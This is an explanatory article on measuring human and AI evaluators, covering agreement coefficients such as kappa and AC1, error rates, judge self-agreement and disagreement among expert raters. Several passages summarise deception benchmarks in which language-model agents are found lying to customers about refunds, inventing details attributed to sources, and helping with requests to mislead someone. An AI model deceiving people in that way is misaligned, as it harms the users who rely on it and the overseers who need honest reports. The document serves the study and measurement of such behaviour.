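# Measuring the reliability of human and AI evaluators: agreement, discrimination and composite scores

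## Evaluators, and two ways of asking whether they can be relied on

An evaluator, or judge, is a person or model that assesses what someone or something did, such as a teacher marking essays or a radiologist reading scans. In AI research, evaluators include people who rate a chatbot's replies and language models that rate the output of other language models, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". Evaluators make mistakes, so anyone who depends on them needs a way to score them. Most such scoring measures agreement or discrimination, and an evaluator can do well on one and badly on the other. Agreement is how far two sets of judgements of the same things match. Discrimination is how well an evaluator's judgements separate things that really differ, above all good behaviour from bad.

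### What evaluators do

Clinicians have worked as evaluators for far longer than language models have. During a birth, midwives and obstetricians classify traces of the baby's heart rate. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* points out that two clinicians who classify the same trace differently may choose different treatments. Some clinicians now rate AI systems as well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 language model replies to invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. Each psychiatrist worked alone and used the same rubric to score eight aspects of safety and quality. Developers use ratings like these to train models and build safety filters, and benchmarks use them as the correct answers.

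*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a benchmark that uses an AI evaluator. A language model plays a customer-service agent whose company would rather not give customers what they are owed, such as a refund to the original card. Before the conversation starts, the researchers ask the agent a neutral question to check that it knows what the rules entitle the customer to. After the conversation, a separate model, GPT-5.1, reads the dialogue alongside the written policy and the customer's record and reports whether the agent made a false claim. A lie counts only if GPT-5.1 can quote the agent's words. A model's published deception rate is the share of its dialogues that contain a counted lie, averaged over eight kinds of service.

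The judge in this set-up cost about one US cent per dialogue. People are much slower and more expensive. *LH-Deception* (2025) also used a model to flag deception, and a human expert needed three hours to check the model's verdicts on 16 rounds of a single simulated interaction. At that pace, one person would need about 3,400 hours to check the more than 18,000 dialogues in KnownLieBench.

### The basic terms

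An item is one thing an evaluator judges, such as a transcript, an answer or a pair of answers. A verdict is a yes-or-no judgement of an item, here "flag" or "pass". A score is a judgement on a scale.

A threshold turns scores into verdicts by setting how bad an item must look before the evaluator flags it. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three experts rated 267 AI-written therapeutic replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as inadequate and a 3 or above as adequate. Had they set the threshold one point higher, every reply rated 3 would have counted as inadequate, even with the same expert ratings. An evaluator's instructions can also set a threshold. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), the judge model's rubric has it pass a response whenever the evidence of deception is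 insufficient. This rule limits false alarms but presumably lets some real deception through.

A reference label is the verdict that researchers treat as correct for an item. Sometimes they know it because they planted the fault themselves. More often people set it. For KnownLieBench, two annotators labelled 60 dialogues independently, and a consensus label replaced their verdicts where they differed. Counting a judge model's disagreement with such a label as an error assumes that the people were right. In *LH-Deception*, the human expert and the judge model differed on one of the 16 rounds. In that round, an agent had cited a source for a metric and then proposed a cut-off for it that the source did not contain. The model flagged this as falsification, while the expert saw it as a harmless suggestion.

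Three rates complete the list. "Positive" means "bad behaviour" throughout, much as a positive medical test means that the test found the disease.

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad items that the evaluator flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good items that the evaluator wrongly flags.
- The prevalence is the share of all items that are really bad.

### How an evaluator's errors reach the results

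Suppose that researchers want to know how often a model misbehaves, and that they report the share of items their judge flags. That share mixes bad items that the judge caught with good items that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through the same relation for judges that mark answers right or wrong. In one example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that gets 50% of its answers right will score 60% on average with this judge, and a model that gets 90% right will score 84%. The judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%, so no fixed adjustment for leniency can correct the scores. A larger test would make the scores more precise but would not remove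 the bias.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparisons between models are even less reliable, because a correction that fits the judge's errors on one model may not fit its errors on another. For example, two models might each lie in 20% of their dialogues, with the second model's lies being harder to detect. If the judge never flags an honest dialogue, but catches 90% of the first model's dishonest dialogues and only 50% of the second's, the published lying rates will be 18% and 10%, and the second model will wrongly appear more honest.

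In KnownLieBench, four other judge models regraded stored dialogues from three of the models. Depending on the judge, the deception rates moved by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and in one case by 20. The broad findings held with every judge, and agents ordered to lie still lied more than agents that only had a motive. So an imperfect judge may be reliable enough to show a large contrast, but not to give an exact rate or to rank models a few points apart. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining several versions of the prompt.

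### Three things to compare an evaluator with

Researchers can compare an evaluator's judgements with its own earlier judgements of the same items, with those of other evaluators, or with reference labels. Doctors tend to ask about the first two comparisons. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (2013) says they want to know how likely it is that a colleague, or they themselves on another occasion, would give the same answer. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* treats the two questions as complementary, because variation within one observer affects how sound that observer's own results are, and variation between observers affects whether the results generalize to other observers.

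A judge can agree with itself perfectly and still disagree with human graders. Before settling on GPT-5.1, KnownLieBench had each candidate judge grade the 60 human-labelled dialogues three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same labels on every run and matched the human consensus 91.7% of the time, so it differed from the consensus on the same five dialogues in all three runs. GPT-5.1 gave one inconsistent label and matched the consensus about as often (92.8%).

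Agreement between different evaluators has a similar weakness. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, warns that two judges can share a bias. If both favour whichever of two answers comes first, they will agree closely on verdicts that have little to do with the answers. Only comparison with reference labels can expose a shared bias directly, and that comparison is only as good as the labels.

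### Agreement and reliability in clinical measurement

Medical researchers met these problems long before language models existed, and they distinguished agreement from reliability. According to *When to use agreement versus reliability measures* (de Vet and colleagues, 2006), agreement concerns how close the results of repeated measurements are, and reliability concerns whether the measurements can tell the objects of study, often patients, apart despite measurement error.

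Reliability can change with the items being scored even when agreement stays the same. Suppose an evaluator scores each reply twice on a scale of 1 to 5, and the two scores typically differ by half a point. If the replies range from dreadful to excellent, the scores still sort them well. In a batch where every reply deserves between 3 and 3.5, a half-point discrepancy obscures the real differences. Agreement is equally close in both batches, but reliability is high for the mixed batch and low for the uniform one. Reliability in this sense depends on both the evaluator and the set of items, so a figure from one set may not hold for another.

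People use "reliability" for both ideas. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, note that researchers often use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably, and the official definitions they collected also differ. One set of medical reporting guidelines defines reliability as the ability of a measurement to differentiate between subjects or objects. The American standards for educational and psychological testing define it as the degree to which scores stay consistent when the test is repeated, which sounds much more like agreement.

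Below, "agreement" means that judgements match, and "discrimination" means that judgements separate items that really differ. "Reliability" appears mainly in the phrase "composite reliability score", which means one number made from several measures of an evaluator. On its own, "reliability" refers to neither agreement nor discrimination.

When the aim is to catch bad behaviour, discrimination requires slightly more than reliability in the clinical sense. A judge that always flags the longest transcripts would tell transcripts apart very reliably, but it would not tell good from bad unless the bad ones happened to be long.

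### Three imaginary judges

An invented set of 1,000 transcripts of an AI system at work makes the two ideas easier to compare. The system behaved badly in 100 of them, so the prevalence is 10%, and all the reference labels are correct.

The Constant judge passes everything. Its TPR and FPR are both 0.

| Constant judge | Bad transcripts | Good transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
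| Passed | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The Cautious judge flags a transcript only when the case looks strong. It has a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.01.

| Cautious judge | Bad transcripts | Good transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Passed | 50 | 891 | 941 |

The Sensitive judge flags much more readily, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10.

| Sensitive judge | Bad transcripts | Good transcripts | Total |
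|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Passed | 10 | 810 | 820 |

Raw agreement with the reference labels is the share of the 1,000 transcripts that a judge classifies correctly, by flagging a bad one or passing a good one. It is 90.0% for the Constant judge, 94.1% for the Cautious judge and 90.0% for the Sensitive judge. The Constant judge passes every transcript and so catches no bad ones, yet it has the same raw agreement as the Sensitive judge, which catches nine in ten. It would also have perfect self-agreement, since it always gives the same verdict.

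The true rate of bad behaviour is 10%, but the published rate would be 0% with the Constant judge, 5.9% with the Cautious judge and 18.0% with the Sensitive judge. Anyone who knows a judge's TPR and FPR can recover the true rate by subtracting the FPR from the flag rate and dividing by the difference between TPR and FPR. Lee and colleagues recommend an equivalent correction. For the Sensitive judge this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, and for the Cautious judge (0.059 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.10. For the Constant judge it gives zero divided by zero, and no correction can recover the true rate because the judge's verdicts hold no information about the transcripts.

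The tables also show why it matters how a study defines "false positives". The Sensitive judge wrongly flags 10% of good transcripts, yet half of its flags are wrong, because good transcripts are so much more common than bad ones. The Cautious judge wrongly flags 1% of good transcripts, and about 15% of its flags are wrong. KnownLieBench required its judges to have a "false-positive rate" of at most 15%, but it used the term for the share of flags that the human consensus rejected, which is not the FPR as defined above.

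Real studies do choose judges by raw agreement. For *SWE-DeceptionBench*, a test of deception in software work, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three models with human labels on 100 responses. They picked Kimi-K2.6, which matched 94 of the labels, over rivals that matched 89 and 88. They then used its verdicts to calculate their main results, including that seven models gave deceptive responses to 64% of requests for help in misleading someone. The 94% is probably stronger evidence of reliability than the Cautious judge's 94.1%, because deception was so common in the benchmark that a judge that passed everything would have matched far fewer labels. But the total does not show how many of the six mismatches were missed deceptions and how many were false alarms.

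Other measures separate the Constant judge from the Sensitive one, including Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, and Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. Choosing between the Cautious and Sensitive judges is harder. The Sensitive judge catches 40 more bad transcripts than the Cautious one but raises 81 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to flagged and unflagged transcripts.

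## Agreement: how often judgements match, beyond chance

Raw agreement, also called percent agreement, can be measured between any two evaluators or between an evaluator and reference labels. Some verdicts match by chance, and how many do depends on how often each evaluator uses each verdict. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that accounts for 95% of the verdicts. Two raters who each assign that label 95% of the time, without looking at the items, will agree on 90.5% of them on average (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so two real raters who agree on 90% have done slightly worse than chance.

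Chance agreement also depends on the number of possible verdicts. Two raters who guess at random, with each verdict equally likely, match half the time with two verdicts and a third of the time with three, so 60% agreement is further above chance when there are three.

### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient that subtracts the agreement chance would produce:

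kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kappa is therefore 1 when the verdicts always match, 0 when they match as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often than that.

The expected agreement is how often two evaluators would match if each kept its own flag rate but chose which items to flag at random. The chance that both flag an item is then the product of their flag rates, and the chance that both pass it is the product of their pass rates.

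For the three imaginary judges, the reference labels serve as the second evaluator. The Sensitive judge flags 18% of the transcripts, and 10% are actually bad. By chance, the judge and the reference labels would agree on "bad" for 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8% of transcripts and on "good" for 0.82 × 0.90 = 73.8%, so the expected agreement is 75.6%. The observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.59. The Cautious judge flags 5.9%, which gives an expected agreement of 85.3% and a kappa of (0.941 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.60. For the Constant judge, the expected and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

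Kappa thus exposes the Constant judge, but it hardly separates the Cautious judge from the Sensitive one (Youden's J does).

### Different models of chance

Several other coefficients use Cohen's formula with a different expected agreement. Nobody observes that quantity. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, it follows from a model of how raters would hand out labels if the agreement of interest were absent. Four models are common:

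- Cohen's kappa: each evaluator guesses, using its own frequencies.
- Scott's pi: both evaluators guess, using their pooled frequencies. Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea and extends it to many raters, missing ratings and graded scores. With two raters, yes-or-no verdicts and many items, alpha and pi are almost equal.
- Bennett's S: every verdict is equally likely. With two verdicts, the expected agreement is always 50%.
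- Gwet's AC1: evaluators know the answer for some items and toss a fair coin for the rest.

AC1 counts an agreement as luck if at least one of the two raters was guessing (Gwet, 2008, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*). When someone guesses by tossing a coin, the two agree half the time. It is hard to know how often anyone guesses, so Gwet estimates this from how evenly the verdicts are spread. Coin tosses push the split towards half and half, while a lopsided split suggests that the raters mostly knew the answer. If p is the average share of "yes" verdicts, the estimated share of guessing is 4p(1 − p), and the agreement expected by luck is half of that, 2p(1 − p).

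Gwet also gives an example that shows how much the model matters. Two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both say yes for 118 people. Rater A alone says yes for 5, rater B alone says yes for 2, and they never both say no. The table below compares the coefficients for these 125 people with those for the three imaginary judges.

| Measure | 125 cases | Constant | Cautious | Sensitive |
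|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Scott's pi | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Bennett's S | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Agreement across the same 125 pairs of verdicts looks worthless under one model of chance and excellent under another. AC1 also ranks the Constant judge above the Sensitive one, which is the wrong order for anyone who wants to catch bad behaviour.

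### Is the kappa paradox a fault?

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described how kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, which statisticians have called a paradox ever since. They also noticed that kappa can be higher when two raters differ more in how often they give each verdict. Suppose two raters judge 100 items and agree on 60, and rater A says yes to 60. If rater B says yes to 70, kappa is 0.13. If B says yes to only 30, kappa is 0.26, because chance would produce less agreement.

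Gwet regards the low values as a fault in kappa. His argument starts from two raters who each recognise the presence and the absence of a trait equally well. If each is right about 95% of items of both kinds, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of items however common the trait is. But by Gwet's formula their kappa is 0.81 when half of the items have the trait, 0.61 when a tenth do and 0.14 when one in a hundred does, even though the raters are equally skilled in each case.

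Clinicians face this problem when a diagnosis is rare. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* found that four pairs of raters agreed on diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. For one pair, kappa was only 0.565, while AC1 was 0.757. In simulations of yes-or-no ratings cited in *Multi-Label Agreement*, AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

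The main reply, Vach and Gerke's *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (2023), argues that a given level of raw agreement is less impressive when one verdict dominates, so a sensible coefficient should fall. AC1 rises instead, because its term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two independent raters with the same frequencies would disagree, and that rate shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided. In one of the paper's examples, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and never say no to the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible with those frequencies. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

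Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's claim that AC1 is the less biased measure. Gwet calculated bias as the distance from a "true" agreement that he defined with his own guessing model, so it is no surprise that AC1 came closest.

Vach and Gerke have the stronger argument when the rare verdict is the one that matters. In Gwet's table, the raters said no seven times between them but never about the same person, so nothing in it shows that either could recognise the absence of the trait. AC1 (0.941) is almost the same as raw agreement (0.944), so it makes very little correction for chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also found that the two were close when all the agreement fell on one verdict. The two raters who are right 95% of the time also have a real problem at a prevalence of 1%. When one of them flags an item, the other flags it only about 19% of the time, because most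 of their flags are false alarms.

Still, a low kappa is weak evidence against the raters when one kind of item is rare. The raters may be unable to recognise that kind, or the set may contain too few examples to tell. A reader with the full two-by-two table can compute any of these coefficients and see how many rare items there were.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, left out kappa because its validation sets were skewed by design. It relied instead on raw agreement, AC1 and a relative of Bennett's S. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which also studied AI judges, made AC1 its main measure because few documents are relevant to any given search and kappa fell towards zero in the most skewed groups. The risk with both choices is that a judge that always gave the most common verdict would also score well.

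*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reported raw agreement next to kappa and alpha so that readers could tell inconsistent judging from the effect of skewed labels. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared two models' labels for research papers and reported raw agreement, kappa and AC1. In one part of that study, every label was the same by design, so expected agreement was 1 and kappa was undefined because its formula divides by zero.

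### Graded scores

On a scale of 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger misses more weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

A miss of four points counts four times as much as a miss of one point under linear weights, and sixteen times as much under quadratic weights.

Rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's leave the size of the scores aside and measure whether two evaluators put the items in the same order. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items:

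ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

These measures can differ widely on the same scores. Suppose an expert scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Raw agreement is 0, ordinary kappa is −0.23 and kappa with quadratic weights is 0.71. Spearman's correlation is 1 because the order is identical. The ICC is 1 if the judge's constant harshness is not counted as error, and 0.77 if it is, with an item variance of 1.67 and an error variance of 0.50. An ICC therefore means little unless the researchers say which version they used. It also depends on how varied the items are.

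*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with human raters at evaluating material for legal research on a four-point scale. LLaMA2-70B gave the same score as the humans only 26% of the time, about what picking scores uniformly at random would achieve, and its kappa was 0.07. But its Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.68, second only to GPT-4o's 0.73. Prometheus2-8x7B matched more of the human scores (40%) but had a lower correlation (0.53).

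LLaMA2-70B probably used the scale differently from the humans, for example by giving consistently lower or higher scores. This would matter little to a developer who only wanted to rank documents by relevance, but one who discarded everything scored below 3 would first need to adjust the model's scores to the human scale.

### Where the cut-offs come from

GPT-4o, the best of these six judges, had a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70 and a quadratically weighted AC1 of 0.78. Researchers often describe such values with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary.

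The other common cut-offs, 0.67 and 0.80, come from Krippendorff's advice on alpha. Social scientists who follow it rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Krippendorff also advises setting the minimum according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, but papers that cite 0.80 as the accepted threshold can easily omit this condition. Fleiss proposed another scale, on which a kappa above 0.75 is "excellent". A coefficient of 0.78 could therefore count as substantial, excellent or good enough only for tentative conclusions, depending on the scale.

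With a fixed cut-off, equally skilled raters can also get different grades. The two raters who are right about 95% of items fall from "almost perfect" to "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale as the prevalence drops from 50% to 1%. Kappa also depends on the number of categories. If the categories are equally common and errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong categories, two raters who are each right 85% of the time have a kappa of 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten.

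Using kappa's scale for AC1 is even worse, since AC1 is usually higher than kappa. The clinicians' agreement on schizoid personality disorder was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the scale this way, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* makes the same recommendation. It would be better to base the minimum acceptable agreement on how the verdicts will be used, for example on how large an error the researchers could tolerate in a published deception rate.

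### How far AI judges agree with themselves

The same coefficients can measure self-agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier gave three open models the same items three times, with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, a collection of machine-written summaries, the models judged whether each summary was consistent with its source. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

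The models were less stable on MT-Bench, which tests chatbots on 80 two-turn questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark. The judge reads two chatbots' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Alpha ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.56 for Qwen 3, which gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the items.

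Part of this instability is deliberate, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. Switching the randomness off makes a judge give the same answer each time, but Haldar and Hockenmaier found that it also made the judges match human labels on SummaC slightly less well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of consistent and inconsistent summaries that a judge labels correctly, fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence of a real loss, because balanced accuracy varied by about that much or more between ordinary runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs had a clearer effect, raising balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over an average single run.

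Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs reduces random error but reinforces consistent mistakes. If a judge gives the right verdict on an item 80% of the time, two independent runs will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. If the judge is right only 20% of the time, two runs will still match 68% of the time, but the majority of three will be right only about 10% of the time.

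### Twenty-one AI judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest comparison of these measures for AI judges. They tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. The models judged 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the reference labels are human preferences, and 350 items from JudgeBench, where the labels mark objective correctness. They also judged 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each made of a chosen and a rejected answer.

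On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had raw agreement of 84.8% and a kappa of 0.489. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. They say that chance agreement on MT-Bench is about one third because it has three balanced verdicts, and that raw agreement of 80% to 85% therefore corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

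The arithmetic does not support this. If chance agreement is one third, raw agreement of 80% to 85% gives a kappa between 0.70 and 0.78. With two balanced verdicts, chance agreement is one half, and 85% raw agreement still gives a kappa of 0.70. For 85% raw agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, and with two verdicts that would require one of them to make up more than 80% of the labels. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balancing them lowers it.

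More than half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa probably comes from ties. The raw agreement in this study leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties and on 66% with ties included. Correcting the 66% for a chance agreement of one third gives a kappa of 0.49, close to the values that Norman and colleagues found. Of the 36 points between 85% and 0.49, 19 come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance.

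RewardBench can serve as a check because its pairs have no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement on it was 95.6%, which implies a kappa of 0.91 if the two verdicts are equally common. The reported kappa was 0.898. Norman and colleagues' advice to treat a chance-corrected coefficient as the main result is still sound, because a raw agreement of 85% overstates a judge's reliability. But the size of the gap they found on MT-Bench does not show how much of the judges' agreement was due to chance.

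In *Rating Roulette*, human raters on MT-Bench had an accuracy of 82.7% but an alpha of only 0.478, and Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the difference to chance. However, they measured accuracy against the majority human vote. If that majority included the rater's own vote, that would inflate the accuracy independently of chance.

Norman and colleagues' results on self-agreement are better supported. They set the models' randomness to the minimum and showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position bias should favour each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, but its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988, and its choices were 12.5 points away. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high self-agreement and position bias a paradox, but it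 is no more surprising than the Constant judge's perfect self-agreement.

High self-agreement did not imply bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an alpha of 0.977 but was less than 4 points from an even split. Lower self-agreement also did not make a judge worse at finding the correct answer. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest alpha on MT-Bench (0.888) but came fifth on JudgeBench with a kappa of 0.715, while Qwen 3 8B, whose judgements were very repeatable, came 19th with 0.289.

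The ranking of the judges changed considerably from one benchmark to another. The largest shift is 14 places in the study's abstract but 15 in its main text. The study's table supports 15, with Llama 3.3 70B in 5th place on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A shift of 14 would be correct if Claude Sonnet 4 were missing from the ranking, so that number may be left over from an earlier version with 20 judges. The same omission would explain why the study places both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on every benchmark, although Claude Opus 4.6 is fourth on RewardBench in the full table.

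Some of the changes in rank between the two benchmarks mean little, because the MT-Bench kappas were close together. All 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511, and only 0.03 separated 5th place from 15th. Sampling error alone would put a margin of about 0.03 either way on each kappa, even if all the comparisons were independent. On JudgeBench the kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, so the difference between a judge near the top and one near the bottom is real. Llama 3.3 70B's JudgeBench kappa of 0.283 is therefore more informative than its 5th place on MT-Bench. It matched people's preferences about as often as most of the other judges did, but it was much worse than the leading judges at choosing correct answers.

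## Whose judgement an evaluator should agree with

Developers usually justify an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people, as KnownLieBench and *SWE-DeceptionBench* did. This assumes that the people agree with one another, that their ratings measure what the researchers care about, and that each item has one right verdict. Each assumption fails in some published data.

### Experts who disagree

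The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed little, even though they spent 90 minutes before scoring began practising with the rubric and discussing where their scores differed. Their pooled intraclass correlation was 0.269, so differences between replies accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores. Averaging the three scores for each reply raised the correlation only to 0.525.

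The psychiatrists disagreed most where a bad reply could do the most harm. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The size of this 0.14-point difference is uncertain (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although the deviation for replies about hallucinations is slightly higher in their table.

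Much of the disagreement was systematic. Rater A scored a reply higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. They differed most on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can offer. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, Rater C reported giving high marks only when a reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 from Rater A and a 2 from Rater C gives a 3, which fits neither rater's standard.

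Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which likely reflects the constant gap in strictness between raters. Jafari and colleagues say that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low, but the intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive (0.087), so the scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together.

It is also unclear whether Rater C was strict about everything. According to the study's methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor. Rater C's harm scores averaged above 4.7, but the results section treats them as a sign that this rater saw more danger. If 5 was the best score for harm too, Rater C considered the replies almost harmless.

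A larger panel would show how many psychiatrists hold each view, but it would not settle whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI. The developer has to decide that and put it in the rubric.

Another option is to model each expert separately. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected expert scores for about 300 AI-generated product ideas. The experts' agreement on exact scores was often near zero, but a judge model given examples of one expert's past scores usually matched that expert better than one given other experts' scores. The experts were therefore at least partly consistent in their own standards, though some of the gain may come from the model learning how generously each expert scores.

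### Human agreement as a yardstick

When people often disagree, a judge cannot always agree with all of them. Many researchers therefore check whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a chatbot's reply showed a specified violation. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge.

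The same comparison is less reassuring when people agree poorly with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found a kappa of 0.54 between two experts on its hardest label and 0.52 between an expert and the judge. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models give in when users challenge them, kappa was 0.395 between people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. Both studies suggest that the labels are hard to apply and that the judge is not the main problem. This may be right, but similar kappas do not show that the judge and the people err on the same items. The kappa between people in *Beyond Social Pressure* also comes from only 30 items, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.3.

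In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to find items on which people do agree. Experienced AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, little better than chance. When they held a preference with strong confidence after discussion, they agreed 68% of the time. The final benchmark keeps only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs of proposals.

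Estimated human agreement on these pairs of proposals is 77%. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair, so the two scores in a comparison may come from different people. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the weakest frontier model matched about 41%. The margin of error is about 10 points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

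The 77% is a fair target for a judge that replaces one researcher, but a judge could in principle exceed it. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and the labels and a second researcher's choices are each correct 87% of the time, with independent errors. The researcher's choices would then match the labels about 77% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13). A judge that always chose the better proposal would match 87% of the labels.

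A low score on *TASTE* could mean that models judge research badly or that their taste differs from the researchers'. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs belong to the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which looks more like a consistent difference in taste than like guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers the question. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models reasoned in very little text.

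Comparisons with people can also favour the judge by giving it an easier target. Researchers often score a judge against the median of a panel but score people against one another, and the median is less noisy than any one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each person with the median of the others. On three software benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies fell below this human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

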